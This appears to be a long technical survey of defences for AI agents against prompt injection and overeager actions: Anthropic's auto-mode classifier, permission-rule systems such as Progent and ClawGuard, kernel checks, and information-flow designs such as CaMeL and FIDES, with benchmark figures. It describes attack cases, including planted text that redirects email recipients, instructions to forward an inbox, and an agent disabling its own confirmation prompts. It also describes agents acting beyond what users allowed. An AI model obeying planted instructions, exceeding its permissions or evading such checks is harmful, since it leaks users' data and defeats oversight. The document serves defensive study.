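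| Stress test with ambiguous permissions (253 actions) | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first three rows, from March, show the effect of adding the classifier's second stage. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would have made auto mode very annoying to use, but it missed only 6.6% of overeager actions and 1.8% of attempts to send data out. Adding the second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let through roughly three times as many harmful actions.

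The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from real mistakes by agents. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The figure is also weak evidence about attacks, because nobody had planted instructions for the agent. The 5.7% is more relevant to an agent redirected by planted instructions, though Anthropic generated those cases itself.

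The dangerous commands come from a study Anthropic published in August and were chosen to be obvious. The Apollo Research figure covers attacks that the AI safety firm inserted into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore didn't come only from learning Apollo's examples.

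The last row looks like it comes from another product. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises this test, in which Claude Code ran with Sonnet 4.6 on tasks where permitted and forbidden targets were close together. Claude Opus judged each action, and people checked its verdicts. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded what the user had allowed and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions.

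This is partly because the classifier never judged many of these actions. Only 160 of the 253 were of the kind that auto mode sends to it. Among those, it missed 64 of the harmful ones (70.3%). The other 51 harmful actions were of kinds that auto mode allows without a check, such as edits within the project, so a better classifier would not have stopped them.

BestHub argues that the 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test was designed to create borderline cases. That seems right, but the test still matters to anyone whose agent faces such cases. For example, the situation of a company with separate folders for two clients is closer to the stress test than to a list of obviously dangerous commands. The false positive rate of 19.8% also shows that the classifier had trouble telling permitted actions from forbidden ones, rather than simply being lenient.

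Tests of prompt injection are harder to interpret because the result depends on the agent's model as well as the checker. Auto mode had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks. The checker had almost no successful attacks left to stop, so the score is mainly evidence about the models.

The same test provides more evidence about checking in its results for a rival product, OpenAI's Codex. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, or about 137 of 720. In Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, 5.83% succeeded, or about 42 of 720, which is roughly 70% fewer. Anthropic commissioned the test and notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the result.

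The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many were blocked correctly. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reported that about 10% of its sessions had at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same share if each session had about 26 actions, all of them safe.

### What the checker should read

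A checker that reads everything is most likely to understand what the agent is doing, but it is also the most exposed to attack. In Copilot Studio, the checker receives the outputs of earlier tools, which may include a hostile email, and the agent's stated reason for the call, which that email may have influenced. If the checker is also a language model, the attacker can try to mislead both models with the same text.

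Anthropic removed tool results from its classifier's input for this reason. It also removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't get a call approved by arguing for it, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. A call that would post a file of passwords to an unknown website should fail the check whatever the agent read beforehand and whatever reason it gives.

The classifier was also more accurate without the explanations and tool results, at least in Anthropic's test on overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

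In the BCC example, a checker that didn't see the result of the address lookup could still notice a BCC recipient that the user never requested, but it could not tell whether the "to" address belonged to John Doe. If hidden text had caused the agent to replace that address, the call might look normal. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier has the same gap. If an agent acts on a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up.

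AlignmentCheck, by contrast, reads the agent's reasoning. This can reveal a change of goal that no single tool call would show, but it also exposes the checker to whatever persuaded the agent. Anthropic regards checking actions and reading reasoning as complementary, because an agent may hide its reasons but still take an action that breaks a rule, or take actions that look harmless while its reasoning reveals the problem.

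Removing untrusted text doesn't remove all the attacker's influence, because the tool call may contain words or code from a web page, and the classifier has to read the call to judge it. A command can also have effects that its text doesn't reveal. Rehberger's attack on auto mode did not need the model to obey a planted instruction.

When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they were the user's request. The checker may then mistake them for the user's words and treat everything in them as authorised. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It checks again when the second agent finishes, in case something that agent read has redirected it. If the second check finds a problem, auto mode passes the results on with a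 warning.

### Judging intent one step at a time

Most of the errors Anthropic examined were about consent. The classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

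Giving the classifier more context helped more. Anthropic's main improvement after the Apollo test was to tell it such things as whether a code repository is public and whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, while sending it to a public one may be a serious leak, but the two commands can look identical. Anthropic also put sending secrets outside the company in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. That removes the need to guess, but users with a good reason to send the data must leave auto mode or send it themselves.

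Tool calls are harder to check when an agent runs without a user. When an email starts Microsoft's invoice agent, the only request comes from the outsider who sent the email. If the sender is an attacker, a checker that compares the agent's actions with that request might approve what the attacker wants. The checker needs to compare them with the agent's assigned job instead. Microsoft's format for Copilot Studio has no separate field for the agent's instructions, but it does identify the agent, so a customer's checker could keep a description of each agent's job and look it up.

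Harm can also build up over several calls that each look reasonable. In Microsoft's SharePoint scenario, the user was allowed to open the confidential file, so a checker would have little basis for blocking the agent's call to open it. Defender prevents the leak by blocking the email that follows, but this works only because sending the data requires another tool call.

The history that these checkers receive helps with such sequences. For example, an email to a stranger is more suspicious if the agent has just opened a confidential file. But Copilot Studio's checker receives only recent messages and outputs, so in a long task the important step may be missing from its input. Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls but not what they returned, so its input may show that the agent opened a file but not that the file was confidential.

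Data can leak without any suspicious tool call. In EchoLeak, it leaked through Copilot's answer. A checker that examines only tool calls could have stopped this only at the retrieval, when the request looked normal.

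## Fixed permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system limits

The checkers described so far estimate whether an action is harmful, and they are sometimes wrong. Fixed permission rules don't require such an estimate. Someone specifies which tool calls the agent may make, with which inputs and in what order, and ordinary code checks each call against that list. The check doesn't use a language model, so text that misleads the agent can't change the result.

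### A rule for an email tool

In Microsoft's example of the suspicious BCC address, a user asked an agent to email a customer called John Doe. A rule for that task could look like this:

```
allow       send_email
when        to == "john.doe@customer.example"
            and bcc.length == 0
if blocked  tell the agent: "Only John Doe may receive this email."
```

The form is adapted from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a research system that sits between an agent and its tools. Progent evaluates each proposed call in this order:

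1. It selects the rules for the tool in question, here send_email.
2. It puts rules that forbid calls ahead of rules that allow them.
3. It fills in each rule's conditions with the inputs of the actual call.
4. The first rule whose conditions hold decides whether the call runs.
5. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call.

An email addressed only to John Doe is sent. The same email with hacker@evil.com in the BCC field fails the second condition, so no rule allows it. The agent then receives the message in the last line and can try again. A rule can also stop the agent altogether or refer the call to the user.

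Rules about the order of actions need a record of what has already happened. Progent changes its list as the task proceeds, so a tool may become available only after an earlier step. In *ActGov* (2026), rules can refer to the agent's history. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker with seven built-in patterns for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of secrets and later posting data to a website.

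Nobody could have written the rule for John Doe before the task began, because the agent gets his address only by looking it up.

### Who writes the rules

Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts Progent's rules from the user's request. In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The task is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent finishes the summary.

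A hostile email might also mislead the model that drafts the rules. Progent therefore compares each new set with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, the solver tests whether

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old).

Progent applies new rules at once if they allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Otherwise it asks for approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

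*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) settles more of this before the agent starts. It works with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The agent's model drafts rules that forbid shell commands and allow access to one website and one folder. The user can edit these rules before they take effect. The operator also sets base rules that keep the agent away from the user's private keys, even if the user's edits would allow access.

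| | Progent | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the task's rules | A language model, which may differ from the agent's | The agent's own model |
| When the user confirms | When an update would allow something new | Before the first tool call, then for any call the rules don't settle |
| Who can add permanent rules | The organisation, developer or user | The operator |
| Where the rules apply | Between the agent and its tools | Between OpenClaw and its tools |

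The published attack success rates are below. The ClawGuard figures are averages over five models.

| System | Benchmark | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB (ten agent scenarios) | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ClawGuard | AgentDojo | 1.4% | 0% |
| ClawGuard | InjecAgent (tool results) | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| ClawGuard | ChatInject (tool results) | 3.1% | 0% |
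| ClawGuard | MCPSecurityBench (MCP tools) | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| ClawGuard | MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| ClawGuard | SkillInject (skills) | 34.3% | 8.3% |

With Progent, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. But Shi and colleagues simulated a user who approves every request, so the solver's check prevented nothing in the main test, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o drafts rules. The first draft without updates brought the rate down to 2.5%, and a careful person who reviewed the rules brought it to 0%. Attacks aimed at the updates raised the rate only slightly in the researchers' own test.

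Without the rules, the models in the ClawGuard study resisted nearly all the attacks in web pages and files, so the first three ClawGuard rows are weak evidence that the rules work. The rules helped much more against attacks in tool descriptions and in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent.

Zhao and colleagues measured utility in separate tests on web, operating-system and coding tasks. OpenClaw kept 87.4% of its original utility when ClawGuard refused every action that needed approval, and 95.1% when the user could approve up to three actions per task. ClawGuard also refused every such action in the security tests, so the low attack rates apply to the setting with 87.4% utility. The study doesn't show how many attacks would succeed with a real user approving actions.

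### When a model drafts the rules

A solver can prove that new rules are no looser than the old ones, but the old ones may have been wrong, and a badly drafted rule gives the same wrong answer every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by testing defences on calls that an agent could have made but didn't. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, which raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent's rules allowed the correct payment, but also allowed payments of 0, 0.01 and 12,000. AC4A, another system with model-written rules, allowed all four amounts when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, AC4A blocked all four, including the correct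 one.

A normal benchmark score may not show this problem, because an attack fails if the agent never proposes the harmful call, even if the rules would have allowed it. The rules are also hard to write. In the rent task, the user's request doesn't contain the new amount, so a rule based only on the request can't either. The amount is in the notice, which is also one of the places where AgentDojo inserts its attacks.

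Research on access rules for ordinary software gives some idea of how model-written rules go wrong. A common mistake is dropping a qualifier such as "for their team", which leaves a valid rule that lets in too many people. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model drafting everything in one attempt got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong and left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that needed one.

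*Reparo* (2026) describes a system in which a model repairs any rule that fails a validity check. Nearly all the finished rules were valid. Their decisions agreed with separately generated tests at least 98.2% of the time in one rule language, but only 76.3% to 80.2% of the time in Rego, where decisions depend on more conditions. Errors in the tests may explain some of the disagreements. Agents may also get better results, because rules for one user's request are usually simpler than those for a whole application.

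Hostile text can also affect how the rules are drafted. Progent's drafting model writes the first draft before the agent has read any emails or web pages, but it does read the tool descriptions. In Microsoft's finance example, an outside supplier changed a tool's description after the company had approved the tool. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

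Later drafts of the rules are more exposed to attack because the model also reads tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules after a hostile tool result. The solver sends any loosening to a person for approval, which helps only if that person recognises the problem.

*ActGov* is stricter. The model only proposes rules, a solver checks them against fixed security requirements, and an administrator reviews them before they take effect. That suits an agent whose tasks rarely change, but an administrator can't review new rules for every request employees make to a copilot.

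### Limits below the agent

Rules on tool calls cover only what passes through the tools. When a coding agent runs a script, the rule applies to one call, but the script may open hundreds of files and contact several websites. Other limits apply to the computer or account that the agent uses, so they cover the script as well:

- **Sandboxes.** A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. Either can keep a hijacked agent away from the user's other files and programs.
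- **Network restrictions.** The agent can connect only to listed destinations, which blocks most routes for sending data out.
- **Read-only files.** The agent can use these files but not alter them. This protects records and the agent's own settings, though it doesn't prevent leaks.
- **Short-lived credentials.** A stolen access token soon stops working, but an attacker can misuse it until then.

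Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on running OpenClaw combines most of these measures. OpenClaw has few built-in security controls, reads text from outsiders, and can download and run skills. Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keep it off ordinary work computers. For companies that still want to evaluate it, Microsoft recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate device. The agent should have its own accounts with few permissions, preferably with short-lived tokens, and should work only with data that isn't sensitive. It should connect only to known destinations that the business needs.

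If such an agent installs a malicious skill, the attacker gets a disposable machine, some limited accounts and data of little value. The skill may also change the agent's saved instructions, which would affect later tasks. Microsoft recommends checking those instructions regularly and rebuilding the machine both routinely and whenever something looks wrong. A full backup of OpenClaw's folder includes its credentials, and even a backup of its working files could restore the planted instructions if the company made it after the attack.

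This arrangement works for a trial, but an agent with no access to real data can't do much of what people want from it. Microsoft says in its guidance that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy OpenClaw at all.

### Enforcing rules in the kernel

Programs open files, start other programs and make network connections through requests to the kernel, known as system calls. Checking these calls in the kernel covers local tools and scripts however the agent came to run them, and a hijacked agent has more difficulty turning the check off. In 2025, planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot's agent mode edit a settings file and disable its own confirmation prompts (CVE-2025-53773), but that edit would not have disabled a check in the kernel.

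*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, which works this way on Linux. A language model identifies the files and websites named in the user's request and what the user wants done with them. If the user asks for a summary of a report, for example, the agent gets permission to read the report but not to delete it. The agent can also edit files in its working folder and contact sites on a trusted list.

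ARGUS pauses any program the agent has started if it tries to send data over the network, change files outside the permitted folders, or delete files that existed before the task. Ordinary code then checks for a matching permission and lets the program continue if it finds one. Otherwise, a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the action fits the task. If it doesn't, ARGUS ends the program but leaves the agent running, so it can look for another way to do the task.

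The test included 126 attack runs and 43 benign runs with real commands on a real operating system. Kashyap and colleagues repeated each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. The mean blocking rate across four models was 74.1%.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without ARGUS | Attacks that succeeded with ARGUS | Benign runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
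| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 74.1% figure includes attacks that the agent's own model ignored, so it overstates ARGUS's effectiveness. The average attack success rate fell from 54.5% to 25.9%, which means ARGUS stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. More than a quarter of GLM-5.2's benign runs had a false alarm, but utility fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average because most interventions ended one program and not the whole task.

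ARGUS did best when an attack produced unusual system calls. For every model, it blocked at least 73.3% of attacks that ran commands, stole credentials or leaked diagnostic logs. For every model except Claude Opus 4.7, it blocked between 20% and 46.7% of attacks delivered through files, search results and web pages. Those attacks used file reads and web requests, which legitimate tasks also use routinely.

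The kernel handles file names, program names and network addresses, but it has no information about why the agent needs them. If an agent sends email through an online service, it connects to that service regardless of who receives the email. ARGUS could allow or block the connection, but the rule that only John Doe may receive the message has to apply to the tool call.

### Misuse of a permitted action

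The rule for John Doe restricts who receives the email but not what it contains. If a planted instruction makes the agent paste another customer's records into the message, the email still goes out because the tool and the recipient are permitted. The problem is worse for the invoice agent, because the sender it is allowed to answer may be the attacker.

Extra conditions can catch some of these cases. For example, a rule could ban attachments or block any message containing a number formatted like a bank account number. But a correct answer to a supplier's question about payment terms may use much the same words as an improper disclosure of another supplier's terms. Telling them apart requires knowing who is entitled to the information, which can't be determined from the recipient's address or the wording. Labels that record where each piece of data came from can help, but they require a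 different kind of system.

Sandboxes have the same weakness. Yang gives the example of an agent that never leaves its sandbox but sends out a customer database over a web connection the sandbox permits. The Claude Cowork leak worked the same way.

The published tests either exclude attacks that use only authorised operations or show the rules failing against them. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, so Progent's 1.0% result doesn't cover them. ARGUS offers no protection against attacks of this kind, such as writing false content to a file that the user asked the agent to edit.

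When Zhao and colleagues examined ClawGuard's failures on SkillInject, the attacks that still worked were of this kind. In one, a skill for editing documents contained an instruction, presented as company policy, to delete paragraphs that mentioned climate or diversity. The user had asked for edits to the document, so the agent could make the harmful edit without using a forbidden tool or file.

### Narrow jobs and open-ended ones

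The main advantage of fixed rules is that they are predictable. The same rules always give the same answer to the same call, and a reviewer can read them before the agent starts. If the agent can send email only through the tool that the rules cover, a rule that bans all outside recipients would stop every attempt to email data to one, whereas a classifier could miss some.

Permission rules are less predictable when a model writes them. They give consistent answers within a task, but the same request may produce different rules the next time. Sharma and colleagues found that the amount of unnecessary access a defence left open varied between models and between repeated runs of the same test.

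How much work the rules take depends on the agent's job. Contoso could write the invoice agent's rules once, allowing it only to create draft records and reply to the sender. If an unusual request fails, an employee can deal with it. A general copilot gets requests that nobody listed in advance, so fixed rules can make it less useful. In ClawGuard's results, the agent with no approvals kept 94.9% of its utility on coding tasks but only 78.5% on web tasks, where it had to deal with a much wider range of pages.

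Progent and ClawGuard both allow two layers of rules, which seems the best arrangement for a general agent. People write a few permanent bans on things that almost no task needs, such as opening password stores, and a model drafts the rest for each task. A mistake in the model's rules then can't remove a ban. Permanent permissions need more care, because in Progent a company rule that allows email to any colleague overrides a task rule that allows email to only one.

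## Tracking where data came from before letting it shape an action

The rule for John Doe can't protect another customer's records, because nothing shows where the text of the email came from. Information-flow control keeps track of that. Security researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes its use in agents as three steps:

1. Label each piece of data as it arrives, to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it.
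2. Pass the labels on to everything derived from that data.
3. Before each tool call, compare the labels with a policy, then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

Like fixed permission rules, the check in step 3 is ordinary code. An email's wording can't change its label either, because the label depends on the email's source.

### How labels combine

A label has two parts. The integrity part is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality part can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a list of permitted readers is more useful.

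Derived data gets the strictest combination of its sources' labels, written with the symbol ⊔. Anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. Anything based on two documents is open only to people who could read both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

In a Microsoft example with no attacker, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya's email previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but isn't entitled to the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, only people allowed to read both emails may read what it writes ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without asking.

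This method is crude. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window influenced a model's answer, so the system assumes that all of them did, even though the reply to Marco might not mention sales at all.

### The two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state two basic rules for tool calls.

**Trusted action.** Suppose the agent proposes a consequential call f(a₁, …, aₙ), meaning one that could do harm. Let ℓ₀ be the integrity label of the context in which the model chose the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of the inputs. The call may run only if

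ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

**Permitted flow.** A call that sends data d to a set of recipients P may run only if

P ⊆ readers(d).

The permitted-flow rule limits what an attacker can gain from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. A hijacked agent could still send Priya something Priya is allowed to read, at a time and for a purpose the attacker chose. The trusted-action rule, used alone, lets the agent send secrets out, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the decision, so the user presumably meant to share them.

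These rules block much legitimate work when applied to an ordinary agent. Once the agent reads one email from outside, its whole context becomes untrusted, and it cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the task. When Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, averaged over the benchmark's four environments. Information-flow control is therefore practical only if the model that makes the decisions can avoid reading untrusted text.

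### One model plans and another reads

Willison had proposed a way to do that two years earlier, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends the controller a command to display $VAR2. The privileged model receives only the variable names, so a hidden instruction in the email never reaches it.

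Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". The design makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake can let raw text reach the privileged model, and a user may unknowingly paste hostile text into the request.

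Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Separating the models protected the plan but not the data that the plan used. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If someone has planted text in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never processes the planted text.

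### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the DeepMind researchers' solution, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which adds labels to Willison's two models. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the entire plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the plan might look like this:

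```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line. Whenever a line calls ask_reader, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns a value in a required format, such as an email address. The model can't add lines to the program or call tools.

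The interpreter also attaches a label, which CaMeL calls a capability, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the label records the value's sources and its permitted readers. In this program, the address comes from the notes, so its label lists the notes as a source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that takes the call, its inputs and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

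If planted text has replaced Bob's address, the program still reaches its last line, but the policy for send_email can block the email or prompt the user because the new recipient isn't allowed to read the file. The planted text could also change the document's name. Bob might then receive the wrong file, but only one he is allowed to read.

The design also improves privacy because the privileged model, and therefore the company that hosts it, never receives the contents of emails or files. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read them instead.

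*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's main results. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which nearly triples the cost of running the model.

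CaMeL has other drawbacks that a benchmark doesn't measure. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and Willison, after two decades of working on application security, was nervous about asking ordinary users to do so. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as error handling, make it hard to predict how information will flow through a program. The paper recommends a smaller language designed for security.

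### FIDES

A CaMeL program can't gain new steps from what it reads. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible because its planning model works in the normal loop, choosing each step after processing the last result. When part of a tool result is less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model still receives the trusted parts, which might include a payment's date and amount but not the description written by the payer.

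The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable itself, but then its context becomes untrusted and the rules restrict what it can do next.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model inspects that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a second variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three. FIDES can include this limit in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an answer too small to contain an instruction, though an attacker can still make that answer wrong.

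The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules, which is a fair measure of what hiding text in variables adds. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about the drop in the average from 84% in the first row to 50% with FIDES. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding text brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning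 model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably show a smaller drop.

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without rules and 21 times against FIDES with its rules turned off, so hiding text prevents most attacks but not all. With the rules on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after reading the records. Across the test, they excluded cases such as calls that the rules had blocked, messages that the policies permitted, and attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's actions. The count of zero therefore covers only attacks that break the rules, and someone who received an altered message might count that as a successful attack.

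In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told the planning model about the labels and policies so that it could avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. Their agent, Prudentia, completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human approval. They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to this approach because the benchmarks let the undefended agent take every action without asking, whereas a real agent without labels has to ask permission before most consequential actions.

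### Patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a more pessimistic view. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what a more limited agent could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to some degree:

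| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
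| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | The contents of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action chosen before the deletion |

The last pattern protects against a hostile user, or one who has pasted in hostile text. For example, someone may try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the system then removes the request before the chatbot quotes a price, so the persuasive part can't influence the quote.

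Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, from a booking assistant to a tool for screening CVs, but give no benchmark scores. They mostly defend each pattern by arguing that it leaves no way for the attack to work. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file included, but could do the same by submitting an ordinary-looking invoice.

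These patterns seem the best starting point for a team with one well-defined job, because some of them need no labels or special interpreter. They help less with a copilot, whose users may ask for anything.

### APEX and the authorisation contract

*APEX* (October 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a contract instead of relying on data labels. A model writes the contract from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The system's designers chose this approach because, they argue, labels get lost or diluted as a model's reasoning transforms the data, and an attack does harm only when the agent acts or releases an answer.

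The contract lists the effects that the request permits and where each input may come from. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the customer with the largest unpaid bill and email that customer a reminder. The contract has four parts:

- obtain the table of unpaid bills
- select the row with the largest amount
- take the address and the amount from that row
- send one email, using only those values.

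It doesn't fix the order of the agent's other work, so the agent can look things up freely. But if hostile text in the table leads the agent to add a Cc recipient or include bank details from other rows, nothing in the contract justifies them, and APEX blocks the email.

APEX makes two checks. The first works backwards from the proposed action, looking for a contract clause that permits each input and a record of an earlier tool result that supports the exact value. The second replaces some untrusted values that the task doesn't need with unique markers. If a marker turns up in a proposed action, the agent must have used information outside the contract. After a refusal, APEX tries to rebuild the action from verified values or hands the task to a fresh agent that hasn't read the hostile text.

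The researchers ran APEX and 13 other defences on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The completion figures below are for tasks with no attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ASB tasks completed | ASB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 94.9% | 0.2% | 92.2% | 51.1% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
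| CaMeL | 76.3% | 1.1% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 0% |

APEX also had an attack success rate of 0% on three other benchmarks and 0.56% on a fourth, SkillInject. Its rate stayed at 0% under three adaptive attacks, while CaMeL's rate on the affected part of ASB rose from 10.75% to 26.25%.

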